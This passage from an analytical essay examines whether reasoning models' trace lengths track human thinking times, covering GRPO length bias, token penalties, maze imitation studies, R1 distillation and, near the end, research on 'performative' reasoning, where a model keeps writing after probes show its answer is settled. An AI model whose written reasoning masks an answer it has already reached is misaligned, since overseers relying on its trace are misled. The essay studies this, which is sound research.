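One attempt at each question is nearly enough when the questions are varied, and the money would be better spent on more questions. But when the questions are similar, a correlation of 0.5 from single attempts would be close to the maximum, and averaging six attempts would make a large difference. Beyond that, the main limit is noise in the human times, which more model attempts can't reduce.

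Arthur's results fall between these two cases. If averaging 25 attempts by gpt-oss-20b helped only by reducing noise, the reliability of a single trace length was about 0.54.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the variation an "irreducible noise floor" for predicting costs. This is right for the bill for a single request, but a researcher who wants to know how long a model's traces usually are for a given question can reduce the noise by averaging over repeated runs.

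Another way to get a stable count is to make the model pick the most probable token at every step, as De Varda and colleagues did with R1. This makes the trace repeatable but not more reliable as a measurement, because it selects one of many traces the model might have written. A small change in the prompt's wording could still produce a trace of very different length. On shared servers, the trace may not even be repeatable, because other people's requests can change the batch size. That can slightly change the rounding, which can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens comes next. Other people's requests can therefore affect the token count as well as the time. Anthropic has also removed the option to always pick the most probable token from its newer models, which reject any request to change the randomness.

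Averaging reduces only the variation between attempts. The average of a thousand traces for the Monty Hall problem would still be short, and a wordy model's average would still be inflated. Averaging also discards the differences between attempts at the same question, which researchers need to tell whether longer attempts succeed more often.

### When a clock is useful

Timing works much better on a machine that the researcher controls. They can run one request at a time, turn off caching and speculative decoding, and keep prompts the same length. A standard model then takes nearly constant time per token, apart from a gradual rise as the text gets longer, so latency grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens.

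Under those conditions, latency is accurate but adds little to the token count. It is more informative for networks that loop, skip layers or reason in hidden vectors, because the token count misses some of their work. If researchers can inspect the software, counting the loops or layers directly would be more precise than timing.

Response time offers a rough check on the token count that a commercial service reports. A researcher can plot latency against reported tokens for several hundred requests and look for answers that took far longer than others with similar counts. A single slow answer is probably due to a busy server. If the same questions are slow on different days and at different hours, the service may be doing work that the count leaves out, or the text may be hard for a draft model to predict.

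## A reward formula that lengthens wrong answers

Even an exact token count depends partly on how developers trained the model. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The original version of GRPO penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. A model could therefore learn to write more when an attempt is failing, whether or not the extra text helps.

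### Scoring a group of attempts

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt receives a score. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in better attempts and lowers it for those in worse attempts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer account of R1's training, describes how this worked for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. A math answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. A separate reward covered the response's format, and neither reward depended on length.

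An attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If only correctness counts, the advantages in a group of 16 depend on how many attempts are correct:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
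| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ [ (1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ ]

G is the number of attempts, Lᵢ is the length of attempt i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. For each token t, ρᵢₜ is the model's new probability of writing that token divided by its probability when it made the attempt. (The full formula also limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.)

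Dividing by Lᵢ gives every attempt the same total weight, however long it is, so each token in a longer attempt gets a smaller share of the reward or penalty.

### Two wrong answers

Suppose half the attempts are correct, so each wrong attempt has an advantage of −1. One wrong attempt has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. The penalty per token is 0.01 in the short attempt and 0.001 in the long one.

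Suppose the two attempts share their first 90 tokens, which contain a mistake. At token 91, the short attempt moves to its answer and stops soon afterwards, while the long one begins a check that never finds the mistake. Training makes both choices less likely, but it pushes ten times as hard against moving to the answer as against beginning the check. After a similar mistake, the model will be more likely to write the useless check.

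Among correct answers, training favors short ones, because an advantage of +1 gives each token 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

Attempts go wrong more often on hard problems, so if a model learns to keep writing whenever an attempt is going badly, its average trace will grow most on those problems, even if the extra tokens never lead to a correct answer. People are also slower on hard problems, so the reward formula alone could produce a positive correlation between token counts and human response times.

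### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and tested a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each attempt's length. If the constant is 1,000, every token in both wrong attempts receives a penalty of 0.001. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

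The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition math with each version of the formula. Under both, responses grew longer as the model earned more reward. With standard GRPO, they kept growing even after reward began to improve more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five sets of test problems, the model's wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and its accuracy held up. The correction also limited the growth in length when the researchers trained a Llama model.

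This is good evidence that the training formula can change how much a model writes without a matching change in what it can solve. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO changes two parts of the formula at once. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds some support. It reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

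Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a limit of 3,000 tokens per response, its average score on the five test sets rose from 38.2% to 51.4%, and it solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size that learned from R1's output needed a much higher token limit to reach similar accuracy. It averaged 54.7% with a limit of 8,000 tokens but only 28.5% with 3,000.

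It is harder to say how much the bias affected R1, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show the division by length that appears in *DeepSeekMath*. The software may also differ from the published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method whose formula has no such division, and all five divided by response length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from earlier stages of training, where every text fills the same length and the division makes no difference.

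Their measurements of R1-Zero give little sign of a bias specific to failures. Before reinforcement learning, the underlying model's correct answers to 500 math questions averaged 621 characters and its wrong answers 1,039. For R1-Zero, the averages were 4,965 and 8,206. Both had grown about eightfold, and wrong answers were still about 1.7 times as long as correct ones. The questions that R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder, which should have widened the gap even without a biased formula. (The averages leave out responses that ran into the token limit, so they may miss some very long failures.)

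Making every trace eight times longer wouldn't change the correlation between trace length and human reaction times if length is measured on a logarithmic scale. The length of DeepSeek-V3's output also tracked human times to some extent, even without R1's reasoning training. So the length bias is unlikely to be the main reason that R1's traces track human reaction times, though it may contribute.

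The bias remains a practical concern. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training that builds directly on GRPO, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using GRPO with similar settings. Several corrections exist. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses one called DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that tokens in long and short attempts have equal weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

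### Growing length and falling loss

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) also attribute growing length to the loss, the quantity that training reduces (for GRPO, J with its sign reversed). But they reject Liu and colleagues' explanation, because a longer attempt increases both the number of terms in the sum over tokens and the length that divides that sum.

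Fatemi and colleagues are right about the total. At the start of an update every ρ is 1, so a wrong attempt with an advantage of −1 adds the same amount to the loss whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. But Liu and colleagues' argument is about how strongly training pushes on each token, which is still ten times as strong in the short attempt. Fatemi and colleagues use the same ratio of lengths to argue that GRPO tends to favor the shorter of two correct answers, so the two teams disagree less than the dispute suggests.

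Their own explanation is that training on a wrong attempt makes all its tokens less probable, including the special token that ends the response, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. Training on a correct attempt makes the model more likely to stop where that attempt ended. Dr. GRPO wouldn't remove this effect, since the end token of a wrong answer still receives a penalty.

The case is clearer for PPO, where a parameter λ controls how far back from the end of a response the reward or penalty reaches. When λ is below 1, most of it falls on the last tokens, and the earlier ones dilute the average:

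average loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

R is essentially the reward and T is the length of the response. With R = −1 and the common choice of λ = 0.95, the loss is about 0.2 for a 100-token response and 0.02 for a 1,000-token response.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's output. They used PPO to train it on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. During training, the responses got longer and the loss fell. The researchers call this direct evidence that reducing the loss drives the growth in length. The evidence is weaker than that, because the loss formula includes length, so longer responses would lower the loss whatever had made them longer. Still, rewards for correct answers can't have encouraged the extra length, because the model never produced a correct answer.

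GRPO had the opposite effect on four problems that the same model couldn't solve. When every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains. The responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because that penalty is smaller for short responses. Depending on the training method, the model learned to write at length or hardly at all on problems beyond its ability, so an observer couldn't tell from either length how hard the problems were.

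If failure encourages long responses, training on problems that a model can sometimes solve should shorten them. The researchers tried this with PPO on only eight math problems, using two models that had learned from R1:

| Test set | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
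| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Responses became 54% shorter on average for the small model and 40% shorter for the larger one. Accuracy fell by one to three points in all six math comparisons, although Fatemi and colleagues describe it as maintained or improved. The overall average rose only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Some of that gain may come from formatting, since the training also penalized responses that didn't put the answer in a box. Even so, the models had evidently been writing thousands of tokens per problem that added little to their accuracy.

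### Charging for tokens

Long traces are expensive, so developers also train models to write less. The simplest approach is to charge for each token:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − c × number of tokens

If c is 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If c is 0.00001, the threshold is one percentage point. Two copies of a model could therefore learn to stop at different points on the same problem if their developers chose different values of c.

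Actual penalties are often more selective. The method in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards brevity only on problems where every attempt is correct. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes Autothink, which reduces the reward for correct answers as they get longer but increases it for wrong answers as they get longer. Its developers want thorough work on failed problems, so they encourage the long wrong answers that Liu and colleagues tried to prevent.

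Developers can create effort settings by training one model with several different per-token penalties. Raschka describes how Thinking Machines Lab did this with Inkling, a model it released in July 2026. During training, the instructions included a desired effort level between 0 and 1, and the developers penalized each token more heavily at lower levels. The company hasn't published the exact formula.

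DeepSeek-V4 has a mode without reasoning and two reasoning modes, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different length penalties and context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), then trained a single model to imitate them. Think Max adds an instruction to use maximum effort and take no shortcuts. A later version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, instead sets reasoning effort on a scale from 1 to 100, and a prompt reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) sets it to 75.

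Token budgets penalize length more harshly. According to Raschka, the Chinese company Moonshot gave its Kimi K3 model a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a simple checkable task and 0 for a wrong one, but −1 for any response that exceeded its budget. A correct answer slightly over the budget would score worse than a wrong one within it. Moonshot began with a generous budget for the maximum effort setting and lowered it to produce the high and low settings.

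Strict budgets can leave a model unable to benefit from longer reasoning. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot alternated between periods with and without a budget. It based each problem's budget on the lengths of correct attempts and applied it only after the model solved the problem often enough. In a test on another Kimi model, this method reduced token use by 25% to 30% with little change in scores.

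OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained gpt-oss to follow its effort settings. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined length penalties with example responses of the desired length. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on medium-effort examples from gpt-oss-120b to give it a medium setting, so one company's choices about length can carry over into another company's model.

### Traces with different prices

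The rewards DeepSeek describes for R1's reasoning did not penalize length, while Kimi K3 lost reward for exceeding a token budget. If R1 wrote 3,000 tokens on a problem and K3 wrote 300, the gap might reflect their training more than any difference in how hard the problem was for each model. Researchers can't correct for this by dividing each count by the model's average, because a length penalty may shorten some kinds of response more than others.

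*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes separating the causes of inefficient token use, such as verbosity, wrong answers and responses that reach the token limit. Separating them helps explain differences between models, but it doesn't put their traces on a common scale of effort.

The same problem arises between two settings of one model. Low and high effort in Kimi K3 come from specialists that Moonshot trained with different budgets, so a 500-token trace at low effort doesn't mean the same thing as one at high effort. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a shorter trace may only show that the model stopped sooner. Comparisons of trace length are safest when the model and the setting stay the same and only the problem changes.

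Even then, the penalty for each token may vary with the kind of problem. Moonshot trained K3 specialists for general tasks, general agents and coding agents at each effort level, nine in all, before combining them. If their token budgets differed, a difference in K3's average trace length between coding and general questions could partly reflect those budgets. This would weaken a correlation across tasks like the one De Varda and colleagues found for R1, but it would matter less for comparisons between problems of the same kind.

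### What a reward for correct answers can teach

Trace length may still be related to difficulty, because a reward for correct answers can also train a model to write more on problems where longer traces help.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, eight of 100 tokens and eight of 1,000, and the opening words determine the length. Two of the short attempts succeed, and so do six of the long ones. Half the group is correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes the openings that lead to long attempts more likely and those that lead to short attempts less likely, even after GRPO divides by length. On an easy problem, seven of the eight attempts succeed at each length, so the positive and negative advantages cancel and training favors neither length. A small penalty per token would make training favor short answers on the easy problem but still favor long ones on the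 hard problem. If the model learns to recognize features that distinguish hard problems from easy ones, its trace length will reflect how much reasoning each problem requires.

R1-Zero's training offers some evidence that longer reasoning was useful. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as its responses lengthened, though the two could have risen for separate reasons. Stronger evidence is that both jumped when DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in training, which suggests that at least some attempts had needed more tokens than the old limit allowed.

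Fatemi and colleagues accept that long responses can become useful. In their account, the loss first makes the model write more, some of the longer attempts happen to reach the right answer, and training then reinforces those attempts. The formula would initially cause the longer responses, but rewards for correct answers would help determine where they persist.

Their results also suggest that response length can still reflect difficulty after a large change in length. Before the extra training, the small model wrote 2.5 times as many tokens on the AIME as on the easier MATH-500. Training on eight problems made its responses much shorter on both, but proportionally more so on MATH-500, which raised the ratio to 3.4. For the larger model, the ratio rose from 2.8 to 3.2. The order of the four test sets by average length stayed the same in both models.

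The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers research proposing that a model's computation should grow in proportion to a task's difficulty. The researchers found that current models don't do this reliably, and they blame training examples that people assembled without any rule for how long the reasoning should be.

People also learn from reward how long to think. A student who loses marks through careless mistakes starts to check answers, and one who runs out of time in an exam learns to skip the hardest questions. The time these students spend on a question is still related to its difficulty. But a student who gets marks for filling the page may also write most on the hardest questions, because the student hasn't found an answer to stop at. To tell this student from the others, the teacher would have to find out whether the extra writing improves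 the answers.

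## Models trained to copy reasoning traces

A model can also learn how long its reasoning should be by training to reproduce worked solutions token by token. Vankov and colleagues suggested that this copying explains the token-count correlations, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions, but they didn't test it. Research on mazes and on smaller copies of R1 shows how closely length follows difficulty in models trained by imitation.

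### A search written out step by step

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small transformer to find routes through mazes. Mazes are useful here because their difficulty can be measured exactly by counting the steps a standard search algorithm takes to solve them.

The algorithm was A* (pronounced "A star"), which dates from 1968. It scores each cell by adding the number of moves needed to reach it from the start to the number of further moves needed to reach the goal if there were no walls in the way. It keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. At each turn it takes the cell with the lowest score off the list, marks it as closed and adds its open neighbors to the list. When it closes the goal, it has found a shortest route.

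In one example, the start is at (18, 11), the goal is at (15, 12) and there are no walls between them. The shortest route has four moves, but A* takes 25 steps to find it, adding 17 cells to the list and closing eight. The researchers had the program print a line for each step, such as "create 17 11 c1 c3" for a cell one move from the start and three from the goal. These lines are the reasoning trace, so the length of a correct trace is proportional to the number of search steps.

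The training data contained 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, each followed by its A* trace and the route. The model had about 380 million parameters, which started from random values, and was never trained on ordinary language. Training did not reward it for solving mazes or penalize it for long outputs. It produced a correct route for 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind.

All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open cells, so they have no loops. Two of the other test types, Kruskal and depth-first, also have no loops, but the remaining two allow them. Drunkard's walk mazes look like caves because a random walk digs them out of solid wall. Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier maze-solving model, have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid.

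### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a longer paper from the same team, report how well trace length followed the number of A* steps:

| Test mazes | Correct routes | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style | 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All five types together | 43.4% | 0.01 | 0.41 |

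On new Wilson mazes, the model put the problems in almost exactly the right order, as measured by rank correlation. The ordinary correlation is much lower, probably because a few traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. About ten such traces in a thousand could produce both correlations. De Varda and colleagues used logarithms, which reduced the influence of extreme values, so the rank correlation is the fairer comparison with their results.

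Imitation can therefore produce a tighter link between trace length and difficulty than any reasoning model has shown between trace length and human times within a task. Harder mazes take more search steps, and the model writes a line for each. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of its correct routes came with a trace that followed the rules of A* throughout. Longer traces did contain more search, but in the psychologists' terms this is processing without commitment, because nothing in the training encouraged the model to limit or increase its search.

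On Searchformer-style mazes, the relation disappeared. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem lies from the training data, not on how much computation it inherently requires. The result supports this less than it seems to, because the model solved none of those mazes. A person answering questions in a language they can't read would also take an amount of time unrelated to the questions' difficulty. By contrast, R1 got nearly all the problems right on most of the tasks where its traces matched human times. A more relevant test would use unfamiliar mazes that the model can often solve, such as Kruskal mazes (83% correct) or depth-first mazes (54%).

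The team also describes trace length as "largely agnostic" to complexity across all the mazes, but a rank correlation of 0.41 indicates some relationship. A second model, trained on Searchformer-style mazes, solved some mazes of every type, and its rank correlation over all five types was 0.51. Differences between maze types may explain part of these correlations, but they are in the same range as many of the correlations between reasoning models and people.

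The model solved five of the 100 grids that had no obstacles inside a thick border, and on some it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. A person would see the route at a glance. A* takes longer because every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same score, so it closes them all. That is eight cells in the example above, and up to 484 if the two points are in opposite corners of the open area. Even that search would take fewer than 5,000 tokens, so the longest traces were long because the model failed to stop. Someone who took trace length as a sign of difficulty would rank these grids among the hardest mazes in the study.

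Larger models show a milder form of this dependence on familiar material. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports how well the length of an answer predicts whether it is correct, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight models scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on a set of competition math problems. On problems from outside that domain, all eight scores fell by 0.08 to 0.22, much less than the collapse in the maze model. Gemma-3-27B had the highest score on the math problems and no reasoning training, so length doesn't need such training to be a useful predictor of success either.

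### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then asked whether the content of the traces mattered. They shuffled the A* traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its own correct route but came with the search trace from a different maze. A model trained on this data writes out a search unrelated to the problem and then gives a route.

The table shows the percentage of correct routes. The first five rows are for small models trained from scratch, and the last three are for Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already learned from ordinary text:

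| Training mazes and model | Text before the route | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, small | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, small | Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, small | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, small | Correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, small | Swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
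| Wilson, Qwen3-8B | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Wilson, Qwen3-8B | Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Wilson, Qwen3-8B | Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

For the small models, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, and sometimes far better. None of the resulting traces was a valid search of the given maze. On Searchformer-style mazes, the advantage held across different random starting values for training and different shuffles of the traces.

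In the swapped data, each trace comes from a different maze, so its length is unrelated to the difficulty of the maze the model must solve. A model that learned this data faithfully would write traces whose length was also unrelated to its problem. Yet having a trace at all raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to 83%. Tokens can evidently help a model even when their number is unrelated to how much help the problem requires. By contrast, gpt-oss's token counts followed difficulty for humans on tasks where removing the trace hardly changed its accuracy.

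It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. The extra forward passes may let the network work on the maze internally while it writes about a different one. The team suggests that consistency matters more than meaning. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them.

The results for Qwen3-8B are less striking than those for the small models, although Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent. Training on swapped traces worked no better than training without traces, and it worked much worse on Drunkard's walk mazes. Training on correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78% to 99%. The content of the trace sometimes mattered for a model that already had broad training, so the finding that any well-formed trace works may be specific to small networks trained only on mazes.

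### Students of DeepSeek-R1

The second line of research concerns models trained to copy R1. In distillation, developers train a smaller student model to imitate a stronger teacher's text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek made six students this way by training Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples. The students learned only from examples of finished text and did not go through R1's reinforcement learning.

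In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these students also match human thinking times, as R1 does. The lead author also wrote the study of effort settings with Wang. The first Chinese idiom in the title describes someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own way of walking. The second describes a student who surpasses the teacher.

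The researchers compared 14 models on six of the seven original tasks, leaving out ARC. The models were R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six students, and six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families, which had been trained to follow requests but not to imitate R1. The researchers prompted the instruction-tuned models to think step by step and counted all the tokens in their output.

| Models | Average cost correlation | Average accuracy |
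|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six students of R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

R1's token counts shared about 41% of their variation with human thinking times, compared with 29% for the instruction-tuned models and only about 12% for the students trained to imitate R1. Learning to imitate R1 helped the students solve more problems than the instruction-tuned models, but it made their token counts track human thinking times less closely.

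Relative to R1's average for each task, the students' traces were about the right length overall and had a similar spread, but their lengths varied from problem to problem in a different pattern. Hu and colleagues standardized each model's trace lengths within every task and correlated the resulting patterns. The students' patterns correlated with R1's at 0.32, slightly less than the 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models, which weren't trained on R1's traces. That difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but imitation didn't bring the students closer to R1 on this measure.

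### Why a constant multiplier is not enough

Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call a linear inflation law. They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy to get the number of tokens it used per correct answer. The students' figures were close to 2.44 times those of the corresponding instruction-tuned models. They interpret this to mean that a student multiplies the length its predecessor would have written by the same factor on every problem.

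That can't be what lowered the correlation, because multiplying every length by the same factor leaves a correlation on log scales unchanged. A hypothetical example with four problems shows this:

| Problem | Human time | Original tokens | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 100 | 244 | 800 |
| 2 | 4 seconds | 150 | 366 | 300 |
| 3 | 8 seconds | 400 | 976 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 16 seconds | 600 | 1,464 | 750 |
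| Total tokens | | 1,250 | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| Correlation on log scales | | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Student A multiplies every length by 2.44, so its lengths correlate with human times exactly as well as the original model's did. Student B's average length is also 2.44 times the original, but it multiplies the four lengths by 8, 2, 3 and 1.25, and its correlation with human times falls to 0.26.

If the two students were equally accurate, the number of tokens per correct answer would be the same for both, because it depends only on averages. The figure of 2.44 is therefore compatible with uneven inflation. The lower correlations mean that something must have lengthened the students' traces by different factors on different problems within a task, and the poor match with R1's own pattern also suggests this.

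Hu and colleagues' broader account of the cause is more plausible than the multiplier. Reinforcement learning rewards a long attempt only if it reaches the right answer, so the model gets some information about when length is worthwhile. Imitation rewards the student equally for reproducing an essential step and a verbal tic, so the student may learn that traces contain phrases such as "wait, let me check" without learning which problems call for a check.

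### Loops and other differences

Some of the gap may come from the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Hu and colleagues set it to zero, so the software always picked the most probable token. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1 and its students, to prevent endless repetition.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found severe looping on hard questions. At a temperature of zero, four of the same six students got stuck repeating themselves in 37% to 76% of their answers to AIME problems, and the smallest did so most often. In another family, the smaller student looped in 30% of its answers and its teacher in only 4%. The researchers attribute this to imperfect learning. When a student hasn't learned to identify the next step that makes progress, restating something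 it has already written becomes the most probable continuation, so it keeps repeating it.

When a model loops, the length of its trace depends mainly on the token limit. Looping probably explains only part of the drop, though. Hu and colleagues used much easier problems than the AIME, and most models loop less on easier problems. If loops had been common, the students' average traces would also have been far longer than R1's. A few loops could still have distorted the results on the smallest tasks, such as the 20 logic problems. Rerunning the students at the recommended temperature, with several attempts per problem, would show how much looping contributed and reduce the noise in single traces. When Arthur averaged repeated attempts, one model's correlation rose by about as much as R1's lead over the instruction-tuned models here.

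The claim that the students fell below "their own" earlier level also needs qualification. DeepSeek made five of the six students from base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues compared them with the instruction-tuned versions, which are related models rather than earlier stages of the students. The students may have lost a match with human times that the base models had, or they may never have had one.

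In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) report a similar result on a very different task. People and models saw a street photograph and a map of the same intersection, and had to say which way the camera was pointing. The researchers sorted 200 examples into three difficulty groups by how long people took to answer. Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew longer from the easiest group to the hardest. A small Qwen model trained on about 4,400 correct Gemini traces wrote nearly the same amount in every group, although its accuracy had risen from 34% to 40%. Further training with reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 44%, but trace length still barely varied between groups. The original Qwen model had shown no consistent trend either, so imitation hadn't removed an existing pattern here.

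### Imitation as a rival explanation

The maze experiments show that imitating reasoning traces could be enough to make token counts correlate with problem difficulty. When the training problems were of the same type as the test problems, token counts learned through imitation alone ranked the test problems almost perfectly by difficulty.

Training a model on traces whose lengths follow human times doesn't guarantee that its own trace lengths will follow them. Models trained to copy R1's traces had the kind of training data that Vankov and colleagues had in mind, but their correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for R1. Copying therefore seems a poor explanation for R1's match. Hu and Wang draw on this result when they say that training by reward produces the match and imitation breaks it.

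That claim goes further than the evidence. DeepSeek-V3 and the instruction-tuned models reached 0.56 and 0.53 without R1's reasoning training, so most of the match doesn't depend on that training. In the map task, adding reinforcement learning to a model trained to copy traces didn't make its traces longer on harder examples. Hu and colleagues also didn't test a student-sized model trained by reward alone. A cleaner experiment would be to train one copy of a small model on R1's traces and another by reward on the same problems, then compare both with human times.

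Models may also learn to imitate before distillation. Every language model first learns to continue human text, including textbooks and worked answers, in which problems with more steps usually have longer solutions. This early training could explain the correlation of 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models. Distillation tests only a later, narrower form of copying, so its failure to pass on R1's pattern doesn't rule out an effect from copying human text.

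It is unclear how far the maze results apply to large reasoning models. The maze model had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and a single algorithm to copy. Valmeekam and colleagues later trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 more mazes of the type it already knew. Its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose to 90%, but it still solved no Searchformer-style mazes. Large models receive rewards on many kinds of problem, and several write more on harder questions, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the maps and gpt-oss did with sums that require carrying. They may have learned a rule about length that also applies to new material, which the maze model had no opportunity to learn.

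Testing the models on unfamiliar problems would help show whether they have learned such a rule. Sums and syllogisms are common in textbooks, so the original correlations between token counts and human times come largely from problems where a copied habit would work best. R1's correlation was close to zero on the invented Italian words. A copied habit could explain that, but so could the lack of obvious steps to write out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need puzzles whose form is rare in training data, whose steps they can count, and which the model usually solves. If the length of R1's traces still tracked human times on those puzzles, copying the lengths of familiar solutions could not explain the match.

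## Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Part of a model's trace may come after its answer is already fixed, regardless of how the model learned how much to write. The length of the trace would then include tokens written after the answer was settled as well as those used to reach it.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point where the answer is settled in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two models that other researchers have compared with people. It calls reasoning performative when a model is internally confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

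### Three ways to find the answer early

The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, is a corrected version of an exam covering 57 subjects, and many of its questions mainly require recall. The harder set, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At points along each trace, the researchers used three methods to try to predict which option the model would eventually choose.

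One method was a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations (the values each layer calculates for each token) and gives a probability for each option. The researchers trained it on traces cut off at random points, so that it would work at any point. According to *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary from Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, probes that read a single token did little better than guessing. The best probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time on the easier set, averaged over every position in the trace.

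In another method, forced answering, the researchers cut off the trace, prompted the model to give its final answer immediately, and recorded its probabilities for the four letters.

Finally, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to the same point and reported which answer the first model had committed to. It could also reply that the text didn't show one, an option that discouraged it from solving the question itself.

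If the probe and the forced answer both match the model's final choice before a reader of the text can tell what that choice will be, the text lags behind the computation. The probe alone would be weaker evidence because it can find information the model never uses, whereas forced answering requires the model itself to produce the answer.

### Recall questions and reasoning questions

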